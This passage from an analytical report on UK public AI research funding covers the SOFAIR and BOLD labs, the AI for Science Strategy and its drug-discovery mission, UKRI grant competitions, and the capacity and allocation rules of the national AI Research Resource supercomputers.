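An outright refusal of further funding seems unlikely. Ministers have presented both labs as national achievements. At BOLD's launch, Kedar Pandya, EPSRC's executive director for strategy, called it a "once-in-a-decade opportunity", although EPSRC had yet to decide whether to give it another £22 million. A smaller or conditional award seems more likely.

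The uncertainty also makes it harder to hire. BOLD advertised for up to 12 senior researchers with an established record, at salaries of up to £84,663, but the University of Oxford could offer them contracts of only 12 months. BOLD was exploring possible extensions, according to *BOLD Fellow in London / Oxford* (2026), an advertisement on the website of ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers. A researcher with a permanent post elsewhere, or an offer from a company, would have to be very keen on the project to accept. Staged funding protects public money if a lab fails to get going, but in this case it also makes it harder for the lab to recruit the people it needs to start.

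### The research hubs and the Alan Turing Institute

EPSRC was already funding groups of universities to work on AI. In 2024 it set up nine AI research hubs with £80 million, or about £9 million each. A lab could receive more than three times that amount. The hubs' themes include generative AI, probabilistic AI, the mathematics of intelligence, healthcare, electronics and edge computing. Newcastle University leads the edge computing hub.

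The Gen AI Hub, an example of the older arrangement, spreads fairly small sums over many collaborations. For example, it gave four university projects a total of £400,000 to build datasets. Projects on its *Live projects board* range from simulating how cells develop to designing efficient models "beyond LLMs and Diffusion Models". The last of these is very close to SOFAIR's aim.

This overlap exists because Barber also directs the hub. According to Niven's *David Barber to lead national research lab to make AI more accessible*, Barber said that experience from the hub had greatly strengthened the bid for SOFAIR and that many hub members were joining the lab. In this case, a modest grant helped researchers find each other, and a larger one followed for the most ambitious part of the work. However, the labs could draw people and attention away from the hubs. UKRI has said little about how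 the labs and hubs should divide the work, except that the labs will work "alongside" the hubs and the Alan Turing Institute.

The Alan Turing Institute, founded in 2015, is Britain's national institute for data science and AI. In *Transforming our world with AI* (2021), UKRI wanted a central organisation "building on the successes of The Alan Turing Institute" to bring the country's AI researchers together. The 2026 strategy mentions Alan Turing but not the institute, and UKRI now lists bringing people together among its own tasks.

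In 2024 EPSRC agreed to give the institute £100 million over five years, or about £20 million a year, twice what SOFAIR and BOLD could receive between them. In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, told the institute to make defence and national security its main focus, and warned that the government might review its longer-term funding in 2026. The focus on defence makes the institute less suited to open-ended research on AI methods, which may be part of what Barber meant when he called SOFAIR "the missing piece in the UK AI ecosystem".

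### Can new methods make up for a lack of scale?

Foerster's case for BOLD, in the University of Oxford's announcement, is that Britain has no hope of beating the largest technology companies on spending, so it should look for fundamentally new ways to build AI. Computer Weekly's *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost* described the government's thinking in much the same way. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

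1. What an AI system can do depends on its methods as well as on computing power and data, so a better method can replace some hardware.
2. Britain cannot match the largest companies' hardware and data.
3. Much better methods exist, and the companies are neglecting some of them.
4. University labs with tens of millions of pounds can find them.
5. Britain will gain more than other countries from a discovery made in Britain.

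The transformer is good evidence that methods matter. It replaced older designs that processed text one word at a time, and it produced better translations after much less training. Few people dispute that Britain lacks scale.

UKRI argued in the March terms that the next advances "will not simply emerge from scaling models", and Oxford contrasted BOLD with a "standard recipe" of ever-larger networks and datasets. But companies are also competing on methods, and the transformer itself came from a company.

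The case for the labs therefore depends on the narrower claim that companies neglect certain kinds of method. This is plausible, because a company that has spent billions on chips and software for transformers has good reason to prefer improvements that work with them, and would find it hard to justify to a product team a replacement for backpropagation that performs worse for its first five years. But companies also fund speculative research, and they publish less than they used to, so UKRI can't be sure what they are neglecting.

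Small university teams have made large discoveries. In 2012, three researchers at the University of Toronto used two gaming graphics cards to train AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the current AI boom. It is less clear that a small team could do this now. Researchers have to test many ideas, and a method that works in a small model can fail in a large one, so finding new methods also takes a lot of computing power. BOLD's first allocation of national computing time, 3 million chip-hours over 18 months, is equivalent to about 230 chips running continuously. That would be enough to train one respectable model, but not to test dozens of ideas at a similar size. According to the University of Oxford, BOLD is trying to raise its total to the equivalent of 5,000 high-end chips, with support from industry and government.

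Whether Britain would keep the benefit depends on its aims. Both labs intend to publish their work openly. If BOLD found a way to cut the cost of training tenfold, an American company could apply it to far more machines within weeks, leaving its lead over Britain as big as before. The Toronto team sold its start-up to Google within months of its success. One better precedent is the image generator Stable Diffusion. Researchers in Munich helped to develop the method behind it, and some of them later founded an AI company, Black Forest Labs, in Germany.

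This is a serious weakness in the argument if the aim is global leadership, as it is in the strategy. It matters much less if the aim is to give British hospitals and small firms AI they can run cheaply on their own machines, because they would benefit from an open method no matter who else used it. The labs' descriptions of their work mostly fit this second aim, which is the better reason to fund them.

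Another difficulty is that existing methods could overcome some of the weaknesses SOFAIR and BOLD aim to fix, such as unreliable reasoning, before either lab has a working alternative. The labs' programmes are meant to last six years, and AI can change a lot in that time. ChatGPT did not exist in 2020, six years before the programmes began.

Some of the labs' work would still be useful if commercial models improved, because those models might still use a lot of energy and be too large to run on a laptop. The labs can also use the new models as coding agents, which could help a team of 80 do the work of a much larger one. The companies have the same agents, though, and more chips for experiments.

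UKRI wants the labs to adapt as the field changes. But after the current assessment, the next full reviews will probably come three and five years into the grants, so the labs will mostly have to decide for themselves when to drop an idea that commercial progress has overtaken.

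## Using AI in other sciences

UKRI's second priority area, "AI transforming research", covers the use of AI by chemists, biologists, physicists and other scientists. A grant in this area might help a fusion physicist use existing AI methods to predict when the plasma in a reactor will become unstable. By 2031, UKRI wants science to be faster and reproducible, researchers across Britain to have fair access to AI tools and data, and groups it has brought together to be solving global problems.

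UKRI's main commitment in this area is to help deliver the government's AI for Science Strategy, which has up to £137 million in funding, five priority fields and a target for drug discovery. UKRI said it would also invest in promising work elsewhere in science, engineering and environmental science, so climate research could still receive funding.

### The AI for Science Strategy

The UK government's *AI for Science Strategy* (2025) sets out 15 actions under two aims. The first is to build British capability in AI that does parts of science by itself, such as choosing and running experiments. The second is to maintain the country's standing in science as AI changes research everywhere. Ministers counted the strategy's £137 million as part of £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, but that doesn't establish whether it is also part of UKRI's £1.6 billion.

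The five fields, with examples of what AI might do in each, are:

- **Engineering biology**, the redesign of cells and biological molecules to make things such as medicines or fuels. AI can propose designs and cut the number of experiments.
- **Fusion energy**, where AI could help control the plasma and make use of decades of old experimental data.
- **Materials science**, where a model can screen thousands of candidate compounds before anyone makes one.
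- **Medical research.** Moorfields Eye Hospital and University College London, for example, built a model called RETFound that detects eye disease and can also predict heart disease.
- **Quantum technologies**, where AI may speed up the design of quantum systems.

Ministers chose five fields where Britain was already strong, where they expected AI to make a difference, and which fitted other government plans. They accepted that the country could not lead everywhere. However, they ranked Britain only in AI as a whole (fourth in the world for research quality and third as a destination for elite researchers), so it is hard to check whether they chose the right fields.

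The funding is also limited. Divided evenly over four years and five fields, £137 million is less than £7 million a year per field. The government therefore concentrates resources on a few "missions", each with a target and a deadline, and funds large teams of scientists, machine learning specialists and engineers.

Much of the strategy rests on the success of AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind model that predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein. DeepMind trained it on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of experimentally determined structures. Researchers had submitted 172,816 structures by 2020, after almost fifty years of work. The AlphaFold database now contains more than 200 million predicted structures. Ministers argued that materials science and neuroscience have no equivalent of AlphaFold because they have no such archive, and they decided to favour making new datasets over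 tidying old ones.

The argument is good but probably incomplete. Proteins also suited AI because the input is a simple string of letters and experimenters can check the answer. A question such as why a patient became depressed has neither advantage, and a bigger archive would not change that.

The government hopes to produce data faster mainly by using robots. At the University of Liverpool, a mobile robot chemist ran 688 experiments in eight days and found a new catalyst without human intervention. In such an autonomous laboratory, software analyses each result and picks the next experiment. The government promised an open call for these laboratories. It first ran an exercise to gather ideas, which closed on 19 December 2025, and reserved the right not to run a competition afterwards.

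### Drug discovery in 100 days

The first mission is to "develop trial-ready drugs within 100 days by 2030" and to help new treatments reach patients faster. It concentrates on the preclinical phase, meaning all the work before the first human trial. This usually takes years, and the government wants to use AI at most of its steps:

1. Researchers choose a target, usually a protein involved in the disease. AI agents could search the scientific literature and genetic data for candidates that no person would have time to find.
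2. They look for a molecule that binds to the target. The government has put £8 million into OpenBind, a group of laboratories that is measuring how drugs attach to proteins, so that models can learn to predict it.
3. They adjust the molecule until the body absorbs it, carries it to the right place and breaks it down without harm. Models can predict some of this, though toxicity is difficult.
4. They test it in cells and usually in animals. Animal studies alone can use up a large part of 100 days, which is one reason for a £30 million research hub that will develop other kinds of test.

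Unlike most of UKRI's own outcomes for 2031, the mission has both a numerical target and a deadline. But the government did not publish a starting figure or a way of measuring progress.

The most important question is the point from which time is measured. A team that already knows its target and has a promising molecule might need only the last two of the four steps, while a team starting from a poorly understood disease has to do all four and could spend years on the first.

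The kind of drug matters almost as much. The government pointed out that an mRNA vaccine against COVID-19 was available in 63 days because scientists had already developed the underlying technology for other diseases. If a new vaccine on an existing platform counts, that vaccine met the target ten years early. Producing a new pill for Alzheimer's disease in 100 days would be an extraordinary achievement. The target's wording covers both, and it doesn't specify how many successes the government wants beyond using the plural "drugs".

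Credit will also be hard to assign. Isomorphic Labs, a drug design company that came out of DeepMind, works in London, and its private funding far exceeds the mission's budget. If it produced a trial-ready drug in 100 days, ministers could call the mission a success even though public funding had contributed little.

The strategy's only regular check is on computing. The government offered teams working on the mission most of a national supercomputer for up to two weeks, and said it would review such allocations every 12 months against the mission's aims. A fairer test would be to record when each project starts, publish the typical time to a trial-ready drug, and track how many of the drugs pass their first human trials. The trial results matter because a team could meet the deadline with a poor drug.

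DSIT and UKRI were to choose a few further missions in 2026, but the government abolished DSIT in July. Other parts of government are backing drug discovery separately. In November, the state's AI investment unit supported Potential Sciences, a startup that uses AI to design medicines, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI puts cash and compute behind UK startup* (2026).

### The adoption call, step by step

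The clearest example of how UKRI awards grants in this priority area is the competition "UKRI Enabling AI adoption across science and engineering". UKRI published it on 17 September 2026, with a total of £5 million for "ambitious and exploratory" projects. *Future research and innovation funding opportunities*, UKRI's list of upcoming competitions, places it in UKRI's priority programme for the eight Industrial Strategy sectors.

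**Forming a team.** Applicants had to work at a British research organisation eligible for UKRI money, such as a university. Companies and most foreign researchers could join only as project partners. Researchers covered by agreements with Norway's research council or with IIASA, an international research institute near Vienna, could be co-leads.

UKRI wanted projects that combined expertise in AI with "domain" expertise, meaning knowledge of the science being studied. Suppose a battery chemist wants to use an AI model to predict which electrolytes will last longest. The chemist knows that two of the laboratory's instruments give slightly different readings, and an AI specialist can check whether the model's predictions are based on chemistry or only on the differences between the instruments. Working alone, either of them could easily publish a wrong result.

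A project does not always need to benefit AI research and the other science equally. In an earlier competition for research hubs in the physical sciences and engineering, UKRI told applicants that they "need not necessarily advance the state of the art in all areas". This is sensible because chemists, for example, often need a well-understood method, but it makes such projects less attractive to AI researchers, whose careers depend on new methods.

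A project could cost up to £250,000 and last up to a year. UKRI pays its usual 80%, or £200,000 at most, so £5 million would pay for 25 projects of the maximum size.

Applicants had nine weeks to apply, from 29 September to 1 December, compared with four weeks for bidders for the fundamental AI laboratory. UKRI did not accept projects that it or any other funder had already rejected, unless UKRI had invited the team to reapply.

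UKRI set no limit on the number of bids at first, but kept the option of adding one if it received more than it could assess. All winning projects must start on 26 April 2027, less than five months after the deadline. The funding was not certain when UKRI invited bids, because it depends on approval of a full business case, the document a public body uses to justify a spending plan.

A team can find out in a year whether a problem suits AI, but that is rarely long enough to build a good dataset, train a model on it and confirm the predictions by experiment, particularly if the team has to hire someone first. The grants are therefore best seen as funding for pilot studies. That is a reasonable use of £5 million, since many of the ideas will fail and small grants limit the money lost. But it is nearly the opposite of the long-term funding for large teams that ministers promised in the AI for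 Science Strategy, and a pilot that works will need another grant by spring 2028.

### Other awards in 2026

UKRI is running a similar but much smaller competition for AI in the social sciences. It expects to fund about four projects with a combined cost of up to £875,000. They can last a year and must start by 31 March 2027.

Larger sums have gone to individuals. UKRI's *Turing AI Pioneer Interdisciplinary Fellowships* (2025) describes a £22 million scheme, to which all seven research councils contributed, for established researchers who have no background in AI itself and want to use it in their own field. Each fellowship lasts up to three years and can cost up to £2.19 million, almost nine times the limit in the adoption call. Applicants to the final round, UKRI's *Turing AI pioneer interdisciplinary fellowships*, had to name an AI expert who would work with them. The idea is that a scientist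 who learns to use AI well will teach colleagues, which a visiting specialist may not stay long enough to do.

In October UKRI announced 20 new Turing AI Fellows, whose work ranges from personalised medicine to nuclear safety. Downie (2026) reported in *University Of Glasgow Researcher Awarded Prestigious UKRI AI Fellowship* that one of them, Roisin Buckley of the University of Glasgow, is developing AI tools to work out what lies beneath the ground and the seabed. Developers of offshore wind farms and other large projects lose time and money when the ground differs from what they expected.

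Two other public schemes support similar work. The UK government invited researchers at universities, companies and charities to apply for large amounts of computing time for work in the five priority fields. It also accepted proposals for AI systems that could later automate discovery in any field. Innovate UK's Frontier AI Discovery competition, which is for companies, has themes on drug discovery and advanced materials, according to *Restricted call*, a notice from C2D3, a data science centre at the University of Cambridge.

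The strongest sign of demand came from outside UKRI, when the research funder ARIA called for proposals for "AI scientists", systems that can reason, plan and carry out experiments. It received 245 applications, the most for any ARIA call. According to ARIA's *AI Scientist* page, in January 2026 it doubled the budget from £3 million to £6 million and funded 12 projects, about one in twenty of those proposed, at an average of £500,000 each. If UKRI's adoption call were as popular, its £5 million would leave many good projects unfunded.

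### Testbeds, shared methods and reproducible science

UKRI wants "faster, reproducible science" through "national AI testbeds and shared methods". Its strategy does not define these terms, but the government's plans give a fair idea of what they could mean.

A testbed is a place to try a technology under realistic conditions before anyone relies on it. For AI in chemistry, this could be a laboratory where a model proposes a compound, robots make it, and instruments test the prediction. Few departments could afford their own. Liverpool's Materials Innovation Factory, which houses some of Britain's most advanced laboratory robots, cost £81 million. A national testbed would let a chemist from a small university test a model without having to build such a laboratory.

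Shared methods include common data formats, software and tests. The best-known test is CASP, a long-running competition in predicting protein structures. The organisers collect proteins whose structures experimenters have worked out but not yet published, so nobody can train a model on the answers. Teams submit predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the real structures. CASP tracked progress for 25 years, and its 2020 results clearly showed that AlphaFold had far outperformed its rivals.

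The government wants DSIT and UKRI to support similar competitions in other fields. One suggestion is a competition to predict the tiny defects that form in materials for fusion power plants. These competitions look like one of the cheapest useful parts of the plan. A good benchmark costs little compared with a supercomputer, and it would let UKRI measure progress without relying on the researchers it funds to judge their own work.

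A result is reproducible if another team can repeat the work and get the same answer. AI makes this harder in some new ways. If a biologist uses a commercial model and the company replaces it six months later, nobody can repeat the analysis exactly. A more common fault is leakage, in which information from the test data gets into the training data. For example, a team might train a model to find tumours in hospital scans and test it on different scans of the same patients. The model can score well by recognising the patients but fail on patients from another hospital.

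Another problem is that chemists usually publish only the reactions that worked, so a model trained on their papers will overestimate the chance that a new reaction will work. UKRI plans to run three to five pilots to collect unpublished "dark data", including negative results and details of how researchers set up their experiments. The government also plans to ask drug and materials companies for access to data from their failed experiments. Companies may well refuse, because the data could save a competitor years of work.

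Speed and reproducibility conflict in the short run, because recording failures, documenting code and checking for data leakage take time that a researcher could spend on the next paper. UKRI has not said how it would measure speed or reproducibility, though speed is easier to show.

### What the Metascience Unit is studying

Metascience is research on research, such as experiments testing whether one way of awarding grants picks better projects than another. UKRI and DSIT jointly set up the UK Metascience Unit, and UKRI assigned it to study how AI changes research practice and culture.

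The unit's main investment here is a set of fellowships for 29 early-career researchers, 18 of them in Britain. Each fellow receives up to £250,000 for up to two years, according to UKRI's *International fellowships to explore AI’s impact on science*, so the 18 in Britain cost at most £4.5 million. The unit excluded people whose main work is building AI tools for science. *UKRI Metascience AI early career fellowships*, the Oxford Law Faculty's notice of the competition, listed suggested topics including the pace of scientific progress, the role of humans and how AI's effects vary between disciplines.

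The projects are quite practical. Danny Maupin of the University of Surrey is studying "epistemic trespassing", in which researchers use generative AI to do work outside their expertise (UKRI, 2025). A nurse researcher might ask a chatbot to run a statistical analysis and be unable to tell that it chose the wrong test. Maupin will combine several kinds of evidence to write guidance for healthcare researchers. Joseph Shingleton of the University of Glasgow is studying how generative AI affects the people who write research software.

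The unit also used the competition to experiment with having applicants review each other's proposals. Each applicant reviewed eight to ten, and UKRI has since adopted this approach in its £10 million competition on explainable AI.

A wider set of metascience grants listed by the UK government includes a project by Alison Avenell of the University of Aberdeen on AI that checks the integrity of randomised medical trials. Doctors rely on reviews that combine many trials, and a few fraudulent trials can change a review's conclusion, so AI checks could make the science more reliable.

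The unit also plans a National AI in Research Survey to measure who uses AI, for what, and how use differs by field and career stage. It would give UKRI a baseline, which the strategy lacks. But a survey can't show whether AI improved anyone's research, and the fellowships are too varied to yield a single estimate of its effect. Most fellows will probably report in 2027, after UKRI has committed much of its early AI money.

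### Does AI raise output or narrow research?

The largest study of the question is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, which Hao, Xu, Li and colleagues published in *Nature* in January 2026. They used a language model to find which of 41.3 million natural science papers relied on AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received almost five times as many citations, and became leaders of research projects 1.4 years earlier.

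Across science as a whole, however, papers that used AI covered a 4.6% narrower range of topics than other papers. Scientists also engaged with one another 22% less in follow-up work. Hao and colleagues favour the explanation that AI draws people towards questions that already have a lot of data.

A typical chemist would almost certainly not see this threefold difference from taking up AI. Scientists who adopted it early may already have been more ambitious or better funded, and would have published more anyway. Much of the data also comes from before chatbots, when using AI meant building or adapting a specialised model.

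*Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi, Yang, Ginsparg and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on recent tools. It examined about two million preprints, which are papers posted online before review, for signs of text written with a language model. Authors who started using one went on to post about a third more papers in physics and computer science, and over 50% more in biology and the social sciences. This effect size is more believable, although the number of papers measures writing more than discovery.

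Kusumegi and colleagues also found that AI search led people to a wider range of earlier work, which is some evidence against narrowing. The two results are compatible, because a scientist can use a chatbot to find unfamiliar papers but still be limited to topics that have the million examples another model needs.

There is still very little good evidence on how AI affects discovery itself. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024) reported that an AI tool had helped scientists at a large company discover 44% more materials. In May 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where the paper's author had been a doctoral student, said it had no confidence in the data or the findings.

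The most direct lesson for UKRI is that it should not judge this spending by the number of papers, which would probably rise even if researchers used chatbots only to write. Polished prose has also become a weaker sign of quality, which matters for grant proposals as much as for papers. In September 2026 UKRI announced changes to how it assesses grants, partly in response to generative AI.

If scientists move to wherever the data is, the government will influence which questions they ask when it chooses which datasets to fund. Picking five fields where Britain is already strong could narrow the range of research topics further. Paying for data on neglected problems and records of failed experiments could partly reverse this. A fall of 4.6% is too small to justify withholding funding from AI in science, but UKRI should at least track the range of topics its grants cover.

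UKRI is also well placed to produce the missing evidence. Its competitions usually attract more good proposals than it can fund, so it could choose at random among those that reviewers rate about equally, then compare what the funded and unfunded applicants discover over the next few years. The adoption call's 25 or so grants are enough to detect only a very large effect, so UKRI would need to combine several competitions.

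## Computing power and data

UKRI's sixth priority area, "Building world-class AI-enabling data and infrastructure", covers computers, data and the people who look after them. Screening thousands of chemical compounds or searching for a replacement for backpropagation takes far more computing power than a university department owns. By 2031, UKRI wants researchers to have "equitable access" to greener computing and to have released new AI models built with it. Its main commitment is to help deliver the UK Compute Roadmap, the government's 2025 plan for public computing, which includes expanding the AI Research Resource twentyfold by 2030. Most of the money for this comes from outside UKRI's AI budget line.

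### Why universities share computers

Training a model takes memory as well as speed. With standard methods, the computer needs about 16 bytes for each of the model's parameters (its adjustable settings), because it stores both the value and the information used to correct it. A model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, needs about 112 gigabytes. Each chip in Isambard-AI, Britain's largest public AI computer, has 96 gigabytes of fast memory. Researchers therefore split the model across several chips. These have to exchange results many times a second over very fast connections, so they can't be scattered around a campus.

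Cost is another reason to share computing hardware. A server with eight leading AI chips costs roughly £250,000, about half the largest grant in UKRI's explainable AI competition. Most groups also need chips in bursts. A team might use 500 for a month and then spend half a year analysing the results, so sharing keeps the hardware in use.

DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) described problems with the public computing system. Researchers routinely asked for more time than the machines had, so some scaled back their plans. Many machines served a single discipline, newcomers struggled to work out how to apply, and most of the systems were due to reach the end of their working lives within 18 months.

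Almost half of the users surveyed by the consultancy Technopolis had access to a local or private cluster, according to *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026). National facilities provided just under a third of academics' computing, while companies relied heavily on commercial cloud services.

### Isambard-AI, Dawn and Zenith

The AI Research Resource formally opened in July 2025 with two machines. Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips. Dawn, at the University of Cambridge, has 1,024 Intel chips, according to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*.

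The University of Bristol built Isambard-AI unusually fast. According to the university's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*, the government funded the system in late 2023 and it was completed in mid-2025. A machine of this size normally takes three to five years. The university saved time by housing the computer in prefabricated units that look like four large shipping containers, with no offices or toilets.

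Even new supercomputers quickly fall behind others. In the Top500, an international ranking, Isambard-AI fell from 11th in November 2025 to 15th a year later, and Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th. The ranking leaves out many company machines because their owners do not enter them, so the true positions are probably lower.

The £36 million that UKRI described in February as an upgrade to Dawn has paid for a new computer called Zenith. It uses AMD chips, and the government expected it to increase the Cambridge centre's computing power sixfold, according to insideHPC's *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge* (2026). The university launched Zenith in June 2026, and the first users got access in August. The University of Cambridge's *Zenith Quick Start Guide* lists eight chips per node (individual server) but does not give the number of nodes.

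It is unclear whether Dawn is still part of the national service. Cambridge University Hospitals described Zenith as Dawn's replacement, and the UK government's *AI Research Resource* page names only Isambard-AI and Zenith. However, the University of Cambridge's *Dawn* page presents both Dawn and Zenith as part of the resource.

Buying from Nvidia, Intel and AMD keeps the government from depending on one supplier, as the Roadmap intends, but researchers have to spend time adapting software. Most code written for Nvidia chips in PyTorch, the usual programming toolkit for AI, runs unchanged on Zenith. In Zenith's early months, however, a common tool for launching training jobs worked only within a single node.

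### How a researcher gets time

The AI Research Resource gives out time in chip-hours, meaning the use of one chip for one hour. It charges nothing, and there are three main routes:

- **Gateway** offers up to 10,000 chip-hours over three months, for first-time users and for testing code.
- **Rapid Access** offers small and medium-sized companies up to 20,000 over three months to develop AI products.
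- **AI open access** is for large projects, which can ask for between 50,000 and 1.4 million over six or twelve months.

The latest open access round, for the AI for Science fields and AI-driven discovery, closed on 17 July 2026. It offered about 8 million chip-hours on Isambard-AI, or a sixth of what the machine can supply in a year.

The UK government's *AI open access call* (2026) asked teams to show that they had already used AI chips and could not make progress without more. Academic applicants must be lecturers or more senior. After UKRI checks eligibility, applicants review each other's proposals. Each gets up to five, and anyone who misses the review deadline is disqualified.

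UKRI then sorts the proposals into three tiers. If a group of proposals has 2 million chip-hours available and its top tier needs 1.5 million, UKRI grants every top-tier request and allocates the remaining 500,000 by lottery among the middle tier. If the top tier needs more than 2 million, UKRI can use a lottery there too. Following the middle-tier winners and losers for a few years would provide the randomised comparison that UKRI's grant competitions lack.

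A joint team from UKRI and BIST makes the final decision. Civil servants therefore have a say over individual projects, a choice the Haldane principle leaves to experts when UKRI awards grants. The reviewers' tiers probably limit the civil servants' influence in practice.

Successful teams get computing time but no money, so a university group still needs a grant to pay its researchers. If the grant arrives six months after the computing time, much of the allocation could expire unused. Companies must show that they are paying for part of the project themselves. For a small firm doing industrial research, computing time can make up at most 70% of the project's cost.

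UKRI's promise of equitable access does not fit easily with the Roadmap's principle of "Inclusivity, but not equality". Anyone eligible can apply, but DSIT wanted to concentrate computing time on a few ambitious projects. It also guaranteed shares to the AI Security Institute and the state's AI investment unit, which each decide how to use their own. UKRI and BIST can pause other users' work if something urgent comes up. The requirement for earlier experience is another obstacle for researchers at universities with few chips, though they can start through the Gateway route.

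The first official evaluation, by London Economics for BIST, was very favourable. Salmon reported that 43 universities had used the resource for 414 projects, and that about two-fifths of users said it had led to new innovations, products or services. These users' reports are fairly weak evidence of what the machines achieved, because people who receive free computing time have good reason to speak well of it. A more useful finding is that the machines could meet demand during the period studied, but there were already signs of shortage as start-ups backed by the investment unit began using them.

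### What an allocation can train

A rough calculation shows what these numbers mean for someone who wants to train a language model. Training takes about six arithmetic operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or part of a word in the training text. In 2022 DeepMind researchers found that, for a fixed amount of computing, the best results came from about 20 tokens per parameter. Together these give:

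operations = 6 × parameters × tokens = 120 × parameters²

An Isambard-AI chip can do almost 1,000 trillion operations a second at the precision normally used for training, but real training runs achieve perhaps 40% of that. The figures below for the allocations therefore assume 400 trillion operations a second.

| Allocation | Chip-hours | Operations | Parameters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway maximum | 10,000 | 1.4 × 10²² | 11 billion | 220 billion |
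| Open access minimum | 50,000 | 7.2 × 10²² | 24 billion | 490 billion |
| Open access maximum | 1.4 million | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 130 billion | 2.6 trillion |
| All of Isambard-AI for a year | 47.7 million | 6.9 × 10²⁵ | 760 billion | 15 trillion |

The table makes the allocations look more generous than they are, because it assumes one perfect training run with no failed experiments beforehand. Companies also train small models on far more text than the 2022 rule suggests, since a small model needs less computing power to use afterwards. Meta reported in 2024 that training the smallest Llama 3.1 model, with 8 billion parameters, took 1.46 million hours on similar chips, slightly more than the largest open access award. The biggest Llama 3.1 model took about 31 million hours, which would occupy the whole of Isambard-AI for nearly eight months.

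A university team therefore can't use the AI Research Resource to train a general-purpose model that competes with those of the leading companies. The allocations are much better suited to adapting an existing open model, testing a new training method on a small scale, or training a specialised model of proteins or sea ice, which can be hundreds of times smaller than a general-purpose model.

### The planned additions

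The government and UKRI have five main additions under way. Two of them cost £750 million each and are easy to confuse.

| Addition | Public money | Source of the money | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud capacity for the AI Research Resource | Up to £250 million | Probably the department's £1 billion for expansion | Pilot for about 20 small companies |
| Zenith, Cambridge | £36 million | The department and UKRI jointly | Early access since August |
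| New AI supercomputer with several kinds of chip | £750 million | Probably the department's £1 billion | Search for a host began in summer |
| National supercomputing service, Edinburgh | Up to £750 million | UKRI's bucket two, outside the AI line | Due to open in 2027 |
| At least four National Compute Resource services | No separate figure | Probably UKRI's infrastructure budget in bucket four | Promised by March 2027 |

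**Cloud capacity.** UKRI's launch announcement described the whole £250 million as cloud computing for researchers. The Roadmap lists "c. £250 million for AI compute infrastructure" and mentions cloud as only one of several things the government would buy, so the amount for cloud services may be much smaller. The £250 million could also include the department's part of Zenith, in which case UKRI listed some of the money twice at the launch.

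The only cloud service so far is a pilot that excluded universities. Small and medium-sized companies had one week in July 2026 to apply for up to £400,000 each in credits, according to the UK government's *Cloud access call* (2026). With about 20 winners, the pilot would cost at most £8 million, or 3% of the announced sum. The Hartree Centre, a UKRI computing centre in Cheshire, distributes the credits and lends software engineers to projects that need them.

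The **National Compute Resource** is a set of supercomputers for researchers in any discipline, whether or not they use AI. In its delivery plan for 2026-27, UKRI promised at least four new services with different types of hardware. Zenith is probably one of them, because the National Compute Resource and the AI Research Resource both funded it. The shared funding also makes it less likely that Zenith's £36 million came entirely from the AI budget line.

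Edinburgh's new national supercomputer will replace ARCHER2, which scientists mostly use for simulations, such as of air flowing over a wing. It will also run AI, and DSIT expected it to rank among the five most powerful supercomputers of 2025. The Conservative government announced a machine for Edinburgh in 2023. Labour shelved it the next year, saying the Conservatives had never set the money aside, and revived it in June 2025. UKRI has budgeted £240 million for each of the first two years and £135 million for each of the next two, which is consistent with buying most of the hardware early.

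Keir Starmer announced a new AI supercomputer in June 2026, a few weeks before he left office. DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026) invited universities and other research organisations to say by 10 August whether they could host it. The first phase should open in early 2028 and the full service in the financial year 2029-30. The invitation was not binding on the government. Although DSIT had just closed, the invitation still gave the science secretary the final choice of site.

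### Can the resource grow twentyfold?

The Roadmap sets a target of 420 "AI exaflops" by 2030, up from 21 in 2025. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second. The government has committed just over £1 billion, and the Roadmap splits this into about £250 million at first and about £750 million from 2027. The second sum matches the budget of the new AI supercomputer, so the target probably depends on one machine that had no site this summer.

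The target looks affordable. The first phase of the AI Research Resource cost £250 million, or about £12 million per exaflop. The expansion has about £2.5 million for each extra exaflop, so computing has to become almost five times cheaper. Chips have improved a lot since Bristol chose its hardware. Sunrise, a computer for fusion research with the same design as Zenith, gets 6.76 exaflops from 672 chips, according to UKAEA's *SUNRISE*. At that rate, the extra 399 exaflops would need about 40,000 chips. The budget would allow £25,000 for each chip, including its share of the building and network, which would be tight in 2026 but should be easier by 2029.

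Power is a harder limit. Each of Sunrise's chips can draw about 1.4 kilowatts, so 40,000 of them would need about 56 megawatts, not counting cooling. The government has asked potential hosts for 20 to 30 megawatts. Unless cloud services provide a large part of the increase, the new machine will need chips that do at least twice as much work per watt as Sunrise's.

The measure can also overstate useful capacity. Chips run faster when they use less precise numbers, and DSIT did not say what precision it was counting. Isambard-AI reaches 21 exaflops only with 8-bit numbers and a shortcut that skips some calculations. With the 16-bit numbers common in training, it reaches about a quarter of that. Newer chips can use 4-bit numbers, so the total could rise steeply without an equal rise in useful training capacity.

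More than half of the new machine's budget is for specialised hardware, including £150 million for an advance order of new chips. These chips are for inference (running a finished model), and many inference chips are poor at training. The order may suit scientists who want to run AI agents for days at a time, but it is less helpful to a laboratory such as SOFAIR, which wants to train new kinds of model.

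Demand may still grow faster than supply. Salmon reported a Technopolis forecast that British demand for AI computing would rise roughly thirtyfold, from 33-40 billion chip-hours a year to 1.1 trillion by 2031. These totals are hard to believe, because the current figure is equivalent to about 4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips running all year, which would need more electricity than all the AI-capable data centres DSIT counted in Britain in 2025. Some of the demand must be for computers abroad, and some may be for computing time that people would like but would never pay for.

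Technopolis also estimated that national programmes meet about 15% of demand. Isambard-AI and Dawn together can supply only about 57 million chip-hours a year, less than 0.2% of the forecast's starting point, so the 15% estimate and the forecast can't refer to the same total. The 15% probably reflects who answered the survey, as Technopolis accepted that users of national facilities were overrepresented. The forecast is good evidence that demand is rising quickly, but it is not a sound basis for deciding how large a machine to buy.

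### Sensitive records and FAIR data

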